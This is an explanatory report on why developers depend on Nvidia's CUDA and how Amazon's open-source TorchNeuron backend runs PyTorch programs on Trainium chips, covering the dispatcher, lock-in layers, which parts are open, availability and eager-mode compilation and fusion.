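# TorchNeuron and developers' dependence on Nvidia's CUDA

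## What is CUDA, and why is it hard to leave?

CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its graphics processing units, or GPUs, the chips that do most of the world's AI computing. It consists of a language close to C++, a compiler that turns programs into instructions for the chips, many libraries, and tools for finding errors and slow code. CUDA is free, but Nvidia builds it only for its own GPUs. Most AI developers use it indirectly, through PyTorch, the open-source Python framework in which researchers and engineers write most AI models.

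Other companies make AI chips too, and in October 2026 Amazon released TorchNeuron, free software that lets PyTorch programs run on its Trainium chips. How much such software can reduce developers' dependence on CUDA depends on why they keep using it. The work, time and risk that keep a developer from changing supplier are usually called lock-in.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing capacity at over 60% in its January 2026 data. Google's and Amazon's own chips supply much of the rest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, a common GPU of 2023 and 2024, and multiplies the result by the number of chips delivered. The estimate uses specifications on paper and covers five chip designers, and Epoch AI is least confident in its numbers for Amazon. *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (Koh, 2026) reports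 industry estimates, from unnamed sources, of around 80% for high-end data-centre chips.

### Why AI runs on accelerators

Most of the arithmetic in an AI model is matrix multiplication. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* describes a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, as a long series of these multiplications with lighter steps in between. Multiplying two matrices that each have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns produces about 16.8 million entries. Each entry is the sum of 4,096 products, so the whole calculation takes about 69 billion multiplications. The entries don't depend on one another, so they can be computed at the same time.

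A computer's main processor, the CPU, has at most a few hundred cores, which run varied instructions quickly. Most of an accelerator's silicon is used for thousands of simple arithmetic units that work in parallel. As an example of the gain, Peake cites Google's first TPU, an accelerator that ran neural networks with 29 times the throughput and 80 times the energy efficiency of a CPU.

PBS News' *What are AI chips, and what's so special about Nvidia's?* (2026) recounts that GPUs were first used to assist the CPU. They handled graphics, which requires repeating one calculation for many points at once. Scientists who wanted to use that power for other purposes had to express their problems as drawing tasks. CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007, let them write code that looked like ordinary C instead. Its place in AI dates from 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won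 an image-recognition contest with a neural network that Krizhevsky had programmed in CUDA on two gaming cards.

A kernel is a program that runs one computation on an accelerator. A kernel for matrix multiplication cuts the result into tiles and gives each tile to a group of arithmetic units. It then copies strips of the two input matrices from the chip's main memory into a small, fast memory beside those units, multiplies them, adds up the products and writes the finished tile back. The tiles must be small enough to fit in the fast memory but big enough to keep the units from sitting idle while they wait for data. A fast kernel is therefore designed largely around the details of one particular chip, so porting a program, which means changing it to run correctly and fast enough on different hardware, takes more than translating it into another language.

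### From a line of PyTorch to a kernel

Very few people who build AI models write kernels. Here is a complete PyTorch program, apart from the line that loads PyTorch itself:

```
a = torch.randn(4096, 4096, device="cuda")
b = torch.randn(4096, 4096, device="cuda")
c = torch.mm(a, b)
```

The first two lines fill two matrices with random numbers in the GPU's memory, and the last line multiplies them. The function `mm` is an operator, PyTorch's term for one basic computation. PyTorch has over 3,500 operators, including variants, according to its documentation.

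The Python function is a thin wrapper around C++ code, which checks the arguments and converts them from Python's format into its own. Red Hat's *PyTorch Call Stack Deep Dive* (2026) traced a similar call, for a different operator, and found that it can pass through more than 20 C++ functions between Python and the kernel.

The important stop on that route is the dispatcher, the part of PyTorch that sends each operator to the right code for the chip holding the data. Orenstein (2026), in *How Does the Dispatcher Work?*, describes the mechanism. Each tensor (PyTorch's word for an array of numbers, such as a matrix) carries a set of labels, or dispatch keys, and one of them records the kind of chip where the tensor sits. The program can also switch keys on or off for a while. For every call the dispatcher computes

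active keys = (keys of the tensors ∪ keys switched on) − keys switched off

and runs the code for the highest-ranking key that remains. Suppose the multiplication is part of a training run that uses autocast, a feature that lowers numerical precision where this is safe. Autocast's key ranks highest, so its code runs first: it converts both matrices to a 16-bit format, which makes the multiplication faster, and calls the dispatcher again with its own key switched off. Next comes autograd, which notes down the operation so that PyTorch can later work out how to adjust the model, and then calls the dispatcher once more. Now only the key for the chip is left.

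For that last key, CUDA, the dispatcher's table points to a function in PyTorch's CUDA backend. A backend is the software that runs PyTorch's operators on one kind of chip. The function leaves the multiplication to cuBLAS, Nvidia's linear algebra library, which contains many prewritten matrix-multiplication kernels. cuBLAS chooses a kernel to suit the size of the matrices, the number format and the GPU model, then starts it. Python usually moves on to the next line of code before the GPU finishes.

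This program contains no CUDA code, only the word "cuda", twice. If that word is changed to "cpu", the same third line ends up running a kernel for an ordinary processor. According to Red Hat, most users will never need more than the Python layer. A firm whose code looks like this example would hardly have to change its own lines to use another chip, so Koh's claim that a firm building on CUDA will have its entire codebase tied to Nvidia is too strong in this case. The firm is tied to Nvidia mostly through the underlying code, which other people wrote.

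The design also makes it feasible for another chip maker to supply a backend. As Orenstein explains, a backend must provide a core set of operators, and PyTorch can build many of the others from these. For instance, it can compute a batch of matrix multiplications by looping over `mm`. If a backend lacks an operator altogether, the dispatcher can fall back on a more general one, such as the CPU's. These workarounds help a new chip produce correct answers, but they can be slow. A loop of small multiplications usually takes longer than one kernel for the whole batch, and running an operator on the CPU means copying data off the chip and back.

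### The layers of lock-in

The term "the CUDA moat" covers several obstacles to leaving CUDA, which affect different people. A new backend can remove some of them but barely reduce others.

The most obvious reason is that custom kernels written in the CUDA language will not run on a chip of another design. Some teams write their own kernels because no library covers a new idea or because the library's version is too slow. To change chips, they have to fund a rewrite themselves, and it may have to start from a different way of dividing up the work. These teams are few, but they include the heaviest users of computing, for whom a rewrite can be worth the cost. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025), a study from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the AI company Anthropic runs its work on Trainium entirely with custom kernels in Amazon's own kernel language.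 Peake puts Anthropic's use at over a million Trainium chips, and at that scale a saving of a few per cent would pay for a lot of engineers. A university group with one custom CUDA kernel and nobody who knows another chip would find it much harder to switch.

Nvidia's libraries matter to far more people, though most of them never call one directly. Besides cuBLAS, these libraries include cuDNN, which supplies kernels for common neural-network steps, and NCCL, which moves data between GPUs. When thousands of GPUs train one model, each calculates corrections to the model from its own share of the data. NCCL repeatedly adds up these corrections and returns the total to every GPU, so a slow communication library can waste much of a cluster's computing capacity. Su Lian Jye, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Koh that CUDA appeals to developers because its ready-made software spares them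 from coding complex functions from scratch.

Replacing these libraries is a large job that falls mainly to the rival chip maker. Goldman (2025), in *Inside Amazon’s stealthy chip lab powering its $8 billion AI bet*, counts the years Nvidia spent building CUDA among the company's biggest advantages. But a chip maker only has to write a good matrix-multiplication library once for all its customers, and Amazon has built counterparts to cuBLAS, cuDNN and NCCL. Customers still have to deal with any operators that are slow or missing.

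Third-party packages are a messier problem. FlashAttention, which came out of Stanford in 2022, speeds up the step in which a transformer relates each word of a text to the others. Another package, bitsandbytes, stores a model's numbers in 8 or 4 bits each so that the model fits on a smaller GPU. Both began as CUDA code, and versions for other chips came later. A PyTorch program that imports such a package takes on the package's CUDA code, even if the programmer has never seen a kernel. Developers also build assumptions about Nvidia into plain Python. Many scripts call functions under the name `torch.cuda` to measure memory or wait for the GPU, and some stop, or switch to the CPU without warning, when they find no CUDA device.

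Nobody is clearly responsible for fixing this. The maintainers may be a few academics or volunteers with no access to another kind of chip and little reason to want one. A chip maker can contribute code to the best-known packages but can hardly do so for thousands of them. The problem is therefore left to users, who may discover during installation that one package out of forty does not work, and then have to patch it, replace it or wait for a fix.

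Nvidia also provides tools for profiling and debugging. Nsight Systems shows a timeline of CPU and GPU activity, so engineers can see when a chip is idle. Nsight Compute examines a single kernel and shows whether memory or arithmetic limits its speed, and Compute Sanitizer detects faulty memory access. A rival has to build equivalents, and engineers have to learn to interpret measurements of a different machine as well as use a new interface. Someone who trains modest models with standard code may never miss Nvidia's tools. Their loss matters most to engineers porting code, who need good tools when a program is slow or wrong for reasons they do not yet understand.

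Developers' skills and habits are harder to measure. The *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), published by Air Street Press, which is also an investor, counts how often open AI research cites each maker's chips. Based on counts up to June 1, it projects that Nvidia's chips will receive 44,715 of 49,339 citations in 2026, or about 91%. That is well above Nvidia's share of computing capacity. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but a likely reason for the difference is that much of the work on Google and Amazon chips happens inside a few large companies that publish little about it. The wider research community learns on Nvidia's GPUs, and a new employee is probably familiar with CUDA's error messages but not with those of other platforms.

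Trust in results is part of the same layer. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the sum is rounded back to 100,000,000. Subtracting first gives 1. Kernels for different chips add in different orders, so the results of two correct kernels can differ in the last digits, and these differences can grow over a long training run. They are usually harmless, but a team that has spent months checking a model on Nvidia's GPUs cannot know this in advance, so it must compare training curves and test scores again on the new chip.

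Early users of a chip also run into bugs. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Goldman that when he first tried some small neural networks on Trainium one weekend, certain basic functions did not work correctly. Amazon's engineers improved the system as Anthropic kept testing. A chip maker can lend engineers or cut its prices to help offset this extra work, but the customer's own team still has to judge whether the results on the new chip are as good as those on the old one.

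### Who built the advantage?

Patel and colleagues argue that people outside Nvidia deserve most of the credit for CUDA's hold. They say Nvidia's engineers built the castle, while millions of outside developers dug the moat by contributing to the CUDA ecosystem. They state this as a belief and offer no measurement, and it fits only some of CUDA's layers. Outsiders did produce most of the packages, skills and years of checked results. But the libraries and profiling tools are Nvidia's own, and without a fast cuBLAS, outsiders would have had much less reason to come to CUDA. Nvidia has also supported open-source developers, which Koh notes helped build a large base of users who know its tools.

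The most convincing part of the argument is that a company as rich as Amazon can pay for a matrix-multiplication library, but not for the packages, forum answers and working habits that other people have built up over nearly two decades. If that is right, it makes sense for a competitor to open its software and hope that outsiders build on it. Patel and colleagues interpret Amazon's decision to publish its PyTorch backend, kernel compiler and libraries as this strategy.

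However, much of the code that outside developers have written over the past decade uses PyTorch, which began at Facebook, not at Nvidia. This helps Nvidia's challengers, because every model that calls `torch.mm` adds to the stock of software that any chip with a good enough PyTorch backend can run. Amazon, Google and AMD, whose counterpart to CUDA is ROCm, are all trying to attract developers this way.

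## What did Amazon release, how open is it, and where does it run?

TorchNeuron is a PyTorch backend for Trainium, an AI chip that Amazon designs. The backend lets a PyTorch program put its matrices on the device "neuron", just as a program for Nvidia's GPUs puts them on "cuda". Amazon has published the backend's source code under a licence that lets anyone use and change it, but keeps some of the software underneath closed. So far, customers can use Trainium only by renting it through Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

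### How PyTorch reached Trainium before

Amazon's chip business started in earnest in 2015, when the company bought the startup Annapurna Labs for roughly $350 million. Business Insider's *Inside Amazon's Struggle to Crack Nvidia's AI-Chip Dominance* dates Amazon's first AI chip, Inferentia, to 2018 and Trainium to 2020. Inferentia runs finished models, while Trainium can also train new ones. Patel and colleagues describe the current, third generation of Trainium as a package of eight large cores, whereas an Nvidia GPU has many small ones. Each Trainium core has one engine for matrix multiplication and three for other work, such as the sums and exponentials between multiplications. A kernel that divides its work to suit an Nvidia GPU is therefore a poor starting point for Trainium.

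AWS has written three PyTorch packages for these chips. According to AWS's history of them, torch-neuron came out in December 2019 for the original Inferentia. It could only run models that were already trained, and developers had to compile each model in advance. In 2022 AWS added torch-neuronx, which supported Inferentia2 and Trainium and could also train models. It relied on PyTorch/XLA, which connects PyTorch to XLA. XLA is a compiler, begun at Google, that turns whole graphs of operators into code for a chip.

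Ordinary PyTorch works in eager mode, running each operator as soon as Python reaches it. PyTorch/XLA records the operators and runs them later. If a program multiplies two matrices, adds a third and prints the result, the chip does nothing until the print line. XLA then compiles the multiplication and addition together and runs them. Compiling several operators together can often produce faster code, but the delay makes programs harder to debug. If the multiplication fails on the chip, the error may not appear until the print line. Printing a number halfway through, which is how most people look for a mistake, also forces an extra compilation.

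Programs for many chips had a bigger problem. Patel and colleagues report that PyTorch/XLA did not support PyTorch's standard functions for spreading a model over several chips. Developers had to call separate functions from the XLA package instead, some of which were still labeled "experimental". A team that wanted to train on both Nvidia's GPUs and Trainium could easily end up with two versions of its code.

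In 2024 Business Insider obtained internal Amazon documents about the chips' poor reception. In 2023, the largest AWS customers used Trainium at 0.5% of the rate of Nvidia's GPUs, and Inferentia at 2.7%. Amazon's staff repeatedly named CUDA as the biggest obstacle, and according to one document, Amazon's own software "prevents migration from NVIDIA CUDA". Meta, Netflix and other companies had asked for fully sharded data parallel (FSDP), a standard PyTorch method that splits a model's numbers among many chips and gathers them a piece at a time as they are needed for the calculation. According to the documents, these companies would not "even consider" Trainium for training without it.

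These figures date from before Trainium2 was widely available. An Amazon spokesperson also told Business Insider that Nvidia's lead in usage was partly due to the GPUs AWS had installed over a decade. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why customers turned Trainium down because it lacked one feature, FSDP. TorchNeuron supports FSDP, so it removes that objection. It does less for a company like Snowflake, which rented Nvidia's GPUs from AWS to train its Arctic model. Snowflake's chief executive, Sridhar Ramaswamy, told Business Insider that his team knew CUDA and that switching chips risked unexpected results.

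### The release

Amazon announced TorchNeuron in December 2025 at re:Invent, AWS's yearly conference. On December 22, AWS (2025) released version 2.27.0 of the Neuron SDK, its software kit for Trainium and Inferentia, which included TorchNeuron only for developers who joined a private beta. The public beta came ten months later in version 2.33.0, which the release notes date to October 19, 2026 (AWS, 2026). Bshara, Hundt, Diamant and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing TorchNeuron*, give October 20 as the day the source code would go live on GitHub, to coincide with the PyTorch Conference in San Jose. Cheng (2026), in *Amazon open-sources TorchNeuron to bridge PyTorch, AWS Trainium*, reported the launch at the conference.

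The code is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use, change and redistribute it, even in a commercial product, as long as they keep the copyright and licence notices. The software is in beta, so Amazon may still change how it behaves.

In the newest entry in its release notes, dated November 12, AWS announced a public preview of a plug-in for SGLang, open-source software that serves language models to many users at once. The plug-in runs on top of TorchNeuron and supports models such as GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi-K3. AWS has also announced that the next SDK version, 2.34, will end support for running models through XLA on Trainium2 and Trainium3. Anyone who still does so will have to move to TorchNeuron to stay up to date.

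TorchNeuron works only on Trainium2 and Trainium3 chips, which AWS rents out in machines called Trn2 and Trn3. It supports PyTorch 2.13 and 2.14, on Python 3.12 to 3.14. Amazon kept the old package name, torch-neuronx, for entirely new software, so a forum answer from 2024 about torch-neuronx describes a different program. *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개* (2026), from the Korean developer community PyTorchKR, warns that the torch-neuronx package on PyPI, the public index most Python developers install from, is empty except for a note on installation. Users must point their installer to Amazon's own index instead. The standalone package also requires Ubuntu 26.04, a recent version of Linux. AWS offers ready-made machine images for people who don't want to set this up themselves.

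TorchNeuron doesn't support first-generation Trainium or Inferentia2. Customers on those chips can stay with the XLA-based package, but it supports PyTorch only up to 2.9, five versions behind 2.14. AWS's notices that XLA support will end in version 2.34 apply only to Trainium2 and Trainium3, so the older machines will not stop working then. But eventually new libraries will require a newer PyTorch, and customers on the older chips will have to rent newer ones and convert their code. AWS's history lists 2026 as the final year of torch-neuron for the original Inferentia.

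The customers who adopted Amazon's chips earliest therefore have the most work to do. Someone who wrote a training program for Trainium in 2023 probably used many XLA functions and now has to remove them, while someone who wrote plain PyTorch for Nvidia's GPUs has much less to change. The same goes for users of Hugging Face, whose libraries many developers use to load and train open models. Trainium users had needed an add-on, Optimum Neuron, but PyTorchKR reports that Hugging Face now recommends its standard libraries instead.

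### Which parts are open?

A PyTorch program passes through several layers of Amazon's software before it reaches a Trainium chip. TorchNeuron receives the program's operators, and a graph compiler, neuronx-cc, turns groups of them into instructions for the chip. Developers who want more control can write kernels in the Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI), a Python-based language with its own compiler. The runtime loads the instructions onto the chip and starts them.

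| Layer | What it does | Is the source code open? |
|---|---|---|
| TorchNeuron | Connects PyTorch to the layers below | Yes, under Apache 2.0 |
| NKI Library | Supplies ready-made kernels | Yes, under Apache 2.0 |
| NKI compiler | Translates kernels written in NKI | Promised, but not on AWS's list of open repositories |
| neuronx-cc | Translates graphs of operators | No |
| Runtime | Loads and runs programs, moves data between chips | No |
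| Trainium | Does the arithmetic | No, the design belongs to Amazon |

AWS's *Neuron Open Source Repositories and Contribution* offers source code for "some of its components" and lists eight repositories. Besides TorchNeuron and the NKI Library, they include sample kernels, instructions that help AI agents write kernels, and versions of vLLM and TorchTitan, two popular packages for serving and training models. The list has no entry for either compiler or for the runtime, but it covers repositories that accept outside contributions, so Amazon could have published other code without listing it.

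Surprisingly, developers still can't inspect the NKI compiler, which translates the kernels they write. Amazon called it open source in December 2025, when it was in private beta. *AWS to Open Source SDK for Optimizing AI Processor Performance* gave the first quarter of 2026 as the start of NKI's release under an open-source licence, and quoted David Nalley, AWS's director of developer experience, as saying it was for developers who "need to squeeze every ounce of performance". Those developers can now read and copy Amazon's own kernels, which helps them learn to program the chip.

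In December 2025, Patel and colleagues described Amazon's plan to open its software in two phases. Amazon would first open the PyTorch backend, the NKI compiler, and its libraries for computation and for communication between chips. It would then open the graph compiler and its software for JAX, Google's alternative to PyTorch. A year later, Amazon has completed part of the first phase by opening the backend and the kernel library. A few of the library's kernels handle communication, but AWS lists no counterpart to Nvidia's NCCL and nothing from the second phase.

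A developer who finds an operator missing from TorchNeuron can write it, use it immediately in a private copy and offer it to Amazon. But if the graph compiler makes a correct program slow or faulty, the developer can only report the problem or rearrange the program to avoid it.

A change in version 2.33.0 shows Amazon's control over the compiler. An 8-bit integer can hold values from −128 to 127. When a program converted 200 to this format, earlier versions of the compiler returned 127, the nearest value that fits. The new version returns 200 − 256 = −56, which matches PyTorch on an ordinary processor. Most users will welcome this, but a program that relied on the old behaviour will now give different answers, and nobody outside Amazon can build a new compiler with the old rule.

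Nvidia's software is hardly more open. Nvidia publishes NCCL's source code but distributes cuBLAS and cuDNN only in compiled form. CUDA attracted outside developers with much of its core closed, so Amazon may not need to open everything to attract them. But CUDA had few rivals in its early years, whereas a developer who hits a compiler bug on Trainium can go back to Nvidia. Amazon therefore has more to gain from letting outsiders fix problems.

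### Where can customers get Trainium?

For now, Trainium chips are available only from AWS. Companies can buy Nvidia's GPUs for their own buildings or rent them from many clouds, including AWS. A hospital that must keep its data on its own premises, or a firm with a long contract at another cloud provider, can't use Trainium however well TorchNeuron works.

Amazon plans to change this by selling Trainium to other companies for their data centres. In December 2025 it moved Annapurna out of AWS and into a group under Peter DeSantis, who reports directly to chief executive Andy Jassy. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, trace the sales plan to that reorganisation because it gave the chip group its own profit and loss account. By June 2026 DeSantis had said publicly that Amazon was in talks with potential buyers. ServerNews' *Amazon начала переговоры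 о продаже своих ИИ-ускорителей Trainium сторонним ЦОД* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, reports that he named no customers but pointed to growing demand outside the United States for computing under local control.

On the second-quarter earnings call, Jassy said there was a "real chance" that Amazon would sell the chips outside AWS, according to Chen (2026), in *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*. On the next call, on October 29, he gave the end of 2027 as the date. EconoTimes' *Amazon Tests Trainium in Third-Party Data Centers Ahead of Systems Rollout* (2026) reports that Amazon will sell complete systems, not separate chips, and is testing Trainium with networking equipment at other companies' sites.

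The date could slip. DeSantis told Bloomberg that the main challenge will be getting enough chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them (TechSpot, *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers*, 2026). AWS's own customers will presumably compete with outside buyers for that supply. Jassy said in October that AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds and that customers took the capacity almost as fast, according to a Chinese account of Amazon's conference call (鲍, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, 2026). So for at least another year, developers who want to use Trainium will have to use Amazon's cloud.

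### The size of the business and its main customers

Chen reports that Amazon's chip business passed an annual revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $25 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and was more than doubling each year. For comparison, Amazon (2026) put the run rate for all of AWS at $184 billion in the third quarter. Jassy has also mentioned $50 billion a year, which TechSpot explains is an estimate of what the business would earn if it sold its chips, including to AWS.

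None of these figures is for Trainium alone. The chip business also includes Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor, which does not need TorchNeuron. According to 鲍, Jassy said on the October call that customers' revenue commitments for Trainium and Graviton together had grown more than 20-fold in a year.

Most of the known demand for Trainium comes from a few companies, including Anthropic, with more than a million chips, and OpenAI, which EconoTimes names as another major user. Anthropic initially had a reason beyond the chip's merits to choose it. Business Insider noted in 2024 that Amazon had invested about $4 billion in the company and that the deal required Anthropic to use Amazon's chips. Anthropic has expanded its use enormously since then, which is better evidence than its initial choice that Trainium suits it.

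However, it is weak evidence about TorchNeuron, because Anthropic and OpenAI would be using Trainium whether or not Amazon had written a new PyTorch backend. They want direct control over the chip and write their own kernels. Ron Diamant, one of the engineers leading Trainium's development, told Bloomberg that they will spend heavily on "the last 5% of performance".

*Amazon opens its AWS Trainium AI chips to every PyTorch developer* (Schultz, 2026) names much smaller early users listed on Amazon's website, including Cartesia, which builds conversational AI, and the Lieber Institute for Brain Development, which uses AI to look for psychiatric drugs. Amazon chose these examples to advertise the product, but they are the kind of customer TorchNeuron is for. The number of such customers will be a better measure of its success than Amazon's chip revenue.

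### Does dependence on Amazon replace dependence on Nvidia?

A team that writes plain PyTorch mostly does not trade dependence on Nvidia for dependence on Amazon. It can move its program to Trainium by changing the name of the device, and change it back if the move goes badly. It can also avoid naming any chip maker in its program by using `torch.accelerator`, a set of functions that work with whichever supported chip is present. Bshara and colleagues describe this as the interface PyTorch recommends for code that isn't tied to one kind of chip. A team that keeps its program running on both chips depends less on either supplier and can negotiate better prices, even if it never moves.

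By contrast, a team that rewrites its custom CUDA kernels in NKI exchanges dependence on Nvidia's chips for dependence on Amazon's. The new dependence is in some ways tighter, because NKI kernels can run only in AWS until Amazon sells Trainium elsewhere, while an Nvidia customer who dislikes one cloud provider's prices can take the same kernels to another. Nvidia's customers are still exposed to what Nvidia charges every cloud, though, and lower costs on Trainium may be worth the risk. A very large buyer like Anthropic can also protect itself by using several kinds of chip, but this is hardly practical for a team with two kernel engineers.

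Teams that use Amazon's own higher-level libraries fall between these two cases. AWS encouraged customers to run large models with its NxD Inference library, then put it into maintenance mode in the summer of 2026, and will end support for it on Trainium2 and Trainium3 in version 2.34. Users must move to vLLM or TorchNeuron. These replacements are better for anyone worried about dependence, since vLLM also runs on other makers' chips, but the forced move is a reason to keep Amazon-specific code to a minimum.

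Amazon's answer to such worries is that it is making PyTorch itself more neutral. Schultz writes that the company contributes changes to PyTorch's main code that remove ties to specific chips, for the benefit of all developers. Amazon's argument is that chip makers have to earn developers' business if developers can switch chips without penalty. The contributions are valuable because Amazon can't take back a change once PyTorch has accepted it, and AMD or Google may gain from it as much as Amazon does. Easy switching is also in Amazon's interest for now, since it is a challenger with few PyTorch users to lose, but its promise might be harder to keep if it ever had Nvidia's position.

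The bigger limitation is that, even with neutral code in PyTorch, TorchNeuron depends on a closed compiler and runtime, and only one cloud offers the chip. Amazon also still controls the backend, because the code is in Amazon's GitHub repository, where the company decides which contributions to accept. Patel and colleagues expected the backend to move into PyTorch's main repository around the end of 2026, if the software was mature enough and Meta, which employs most of PyTorch's maintainers, approved. In the October release it was still a separate package. Moving it would give people outside Amazon a say in its upkeep and make PyTorch's developers more likely to notice when one of their changes broke it.

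## How does TorchNeuron run a PyTorch program on Trainium?

TorchNeuron compiles a program's PyTorch operators into executables for Trainium. It can compile them one at a time while the program runs, or compile a whole model together. The loop below, which trains a small network to recognise handwritten digits, works either way:

```
model = torch.nn.Sequential(
    torch.nn.Linear(784, 512),
    torch.nn.ReLU(),
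    torch.nn.Linear(512, 10),
).to("neuron")
optimizer = torch.optim.AdamW(model.parameters())

for images, labels in dataloader:
    optimizer.zero_grad()
    loss = criterion(model(images), labels)
    loss.backward()
    optimizer.step()
```

Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and the data loader supplies 64 images at a time. The model's first layer turns the 784 numbers into 512, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and the last layer produces a score for each of the ten digits. The loop then measures how wrong the scores are (the loss), calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights.

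Bshara and colleagues print a similar loop and label `.to('neuron')` "the only change" from ordinary PyTorch. That is true of the model, but the images and labels must also be on the chip. Data loaders normally leave them in the CPU's memory, so a real script also needs lines such as `images = images.to("neuron")`. A script for an Nvidia GPU already has these lines, with "cuda" instead of "neuron". Changing them takes seconds if the script stores the device's name in one variable, and is tedious but not difficult if the name is typed in many places.

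### How Trainium becomes a PyTorch device

PyTorch's dispatcher chooses a backend by looking up a key for the chip, and PyTorch's source code fixes the list of keys. Nvidia's, Intel's and Apple's chips have their own keys, and PyTorch reserves a key called PrivateUse1 for other companies. A chip maker's package registers its functions under this key and gives it a readable name, which for TorchNeuron is "neuron". *Pluggable PyTorch LLM Inference Architecture with vLLM and AWS Neuron Backends* (Biran, 2026) lists "neuron" alongside the devices for Nvidia's, Intel's and Apple's chips, and developers can treat them all alike in a script. PrivateUse1 also has matching keys for autograd and autocast, so both work as usual.

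Because the key already exists, Amazon can publish a new version of TorchNeuron without asking PyTorch's maintainers to change anything. But a running program has only one such key, so it can't use two types of chip that both depend on it. Few machines contain two such types.

A registered operator can still give wrong answers. According to AWS's *What is TorchNeuron?*, Amazon checks the forward and backward calculations with PyTorch's own operator tests and publishes the results with each release. These results are useful to a team worried about accuracy on a new chip, although tests of single operators can't show how rounding differences build up over a month of training.

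The script above doesn't import Amazon's package because PyTorch loads it automatically. A Python package's installation data can include an entry that identifies the package as a PyTorch backend. When a script runs `import torch`, PyTorch searches the installed packages for these entries and loads the backends it finds. The developer has to import `torch_neuronx` only to call functions specific to Amazon's package. With the older XLA-based software, as AWS's *Multi-Layer Perceptron Training Tutorial* shows, the developer had to import an XLA module, request a device from it and mark the end of each graph in the training loop.

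A script can avoid hard-coding "neuron" by calling `torch.accelerator.current_accelerator()`, which returns "neuron" on a Trainium machine and "cuda" on a machine with Nvidia GPUs. The script then passes the result to `.to()`.

### Following one operator in eager mode

In PyTorch's usual eager mode, the first heavy operator to run in the loop multiplies the 64-by-784 matrix of images by the first layer's 784-by-512 weight matrix.

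On an Nvidia GPU, the dispatcher would pass this to a library that already contains a suitable kernel. *PyTorch + CUDA vs. XLA + TPU* (2026) gives this short path as one reason why PyTorch feels "direct and interactive" on GPUs. TorchNeuron instead creates the executable when the program first needs it. It begins by translating the operator into StableHLO, a format that several AI frameworks use to describe calculations to compilers. The multiplication looks roughly like this:

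```
%result = stablehlo.dot_general %images, %weights,
    contracting_dims = [1] x [0]
    : (tensor<64x784xf32>, tensor<784x512xf32>) -> tensor<64x512xf32>
```

The description includes the exact sizes of the matrices and their number format (f32 is the ordinary 32-bit format), but nothing in it refers to Trainium. Amazon's compiler turns this description into a NEFF (Neuron Executable File Format), which contains instructions for the chip. TorchNeuron then adds the NEFF to a queue of work for the chip.

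Compiling takes far longer than the multiplication, so the first batch is slow. For the second batch, TorchNeuron reuses the executable from its cache. A matrix of another size needs another executable. With 60,000 training images, the loader supplies 937 batches of 64 and a final batch of 32, so the program pauses at the last batch to compile its operators again. On the next pass through the images, TorchNeuron has both versions in its cache.

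TorchNeuron's eager mode follows the same order of events as Nvidia's but relies on a compiler, as Google's XLA does. The compiler makes it easier for Amazon to catch up with Nvidia's libraries. PyTorch has thousands of operators, each of which may receive matrices of any size in several number formats, and a compiler can produce code for combinations that no engineer has tuned by hand. The speed of that code depends on how good the compiler is. If TorchNeuron has no version of an operator, PyTorch runs it on the CPU and prints a warning.

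TorchNeuron stores NEFFs on disk, so a program can reuse them the next time it starts. It looks them up by a key calculated from the StableHLO description and the compiler's settings and version. Machines can share a cache directory, so that one compiles a model and the others load the result. Eager mode and torch.compile both use a second cache, which holds the StableHLO descriptions.

Because the key includes the compiler's version, the first run after an upgrade has to compile everything again. The wait is worthwhile because upgrades correct wrong answers as well as improve speed. AWS's *Component Release Notes for Neuron Graph Compiler* (2026) lists a fix in the October release for incorrect results from `torch.prod`, which multiplies a series of numbers. If the key left out the version, a program could keep loading the faulty executable from disk after the upgrade.

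Once TorchNeuron has queued the multiplication, Python can move on to the ReLU while the chip is still multiplying, as it would with an Nvidia GPU. The program waits only when it needs a number's value, for instance to print the loss. The chip must then finish the calculation, and TorchNeuron must copy the result to the CPU's memory, so printing the loss for every batch can slow down training.

The queue also makes it easy to measure speed wrongly. A timer around `model(images)` mostly measures how long Python took to fill the queue. To time the calculation itself, a developer has to call `torch.neuron.synchronize()` before stopping the timer, which makes the program wait until the chip has finished. Developers timing code on Nvidia GPUs have the same problem and use `torch.cuda.synchronize()`.

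### Fusing operators in the queue

Running operators separately wastes time on moving data. Suppose a program calculates `torch.relu((x + y) * z)` for matrices with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns in a 16-bit format, so each matrix takes up about 34 MB. The addition reads two matrices from the chip's main memory and writes one back. The multiplication does the same, and ReLU reads one and writes one. In total, the chip moves eight matrices, or about 268 MB. If one executable does all three steps, it reads x, y and z and writes only the final result, moving 134 MB in total. Moving the data takes most of the time because the arithmetic is so simple, so the combined version should take about half as long.

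Combining operators in this way is called fusion. Lopes, a computer scientist in Lisbon, described it as essential for running AI programs efficiently, and built an experimental compiler called Torchy to fuse operators in eager PyTorch. TorchNeuron has a similar feature, Adaptive Eager Execution, which doesn't require developers to rewrite their code. While operators wait in the queue, the feature finds sequences it can combine and runs each as a single operator, without changing the order of the calculations.

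Printing a tensor limits which operations TorchNeuron can fuse. If the program prints `x + y` before multiplying it by `z`, the chip has to finish the addition and send the result to the CPU. TorchNeuron therefore ends the sequence of operations at the print, and the multiplication starts a new one.

Fusion can also change results slightly, because it affects when the chip rounds numbers. bfloat16, the 16-bit format that AWS uses as its baseline for training, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. If one operator adds 1 to 256 and another then subtracts 256, the first rounds its result to 256, and the final answer is 0. A fused operator that keeps the sum in a more precise format until the end returns 1. The fused answer is more accurate in this example, but a team comparing Trainium with a GPU may have to find out why their results differ.

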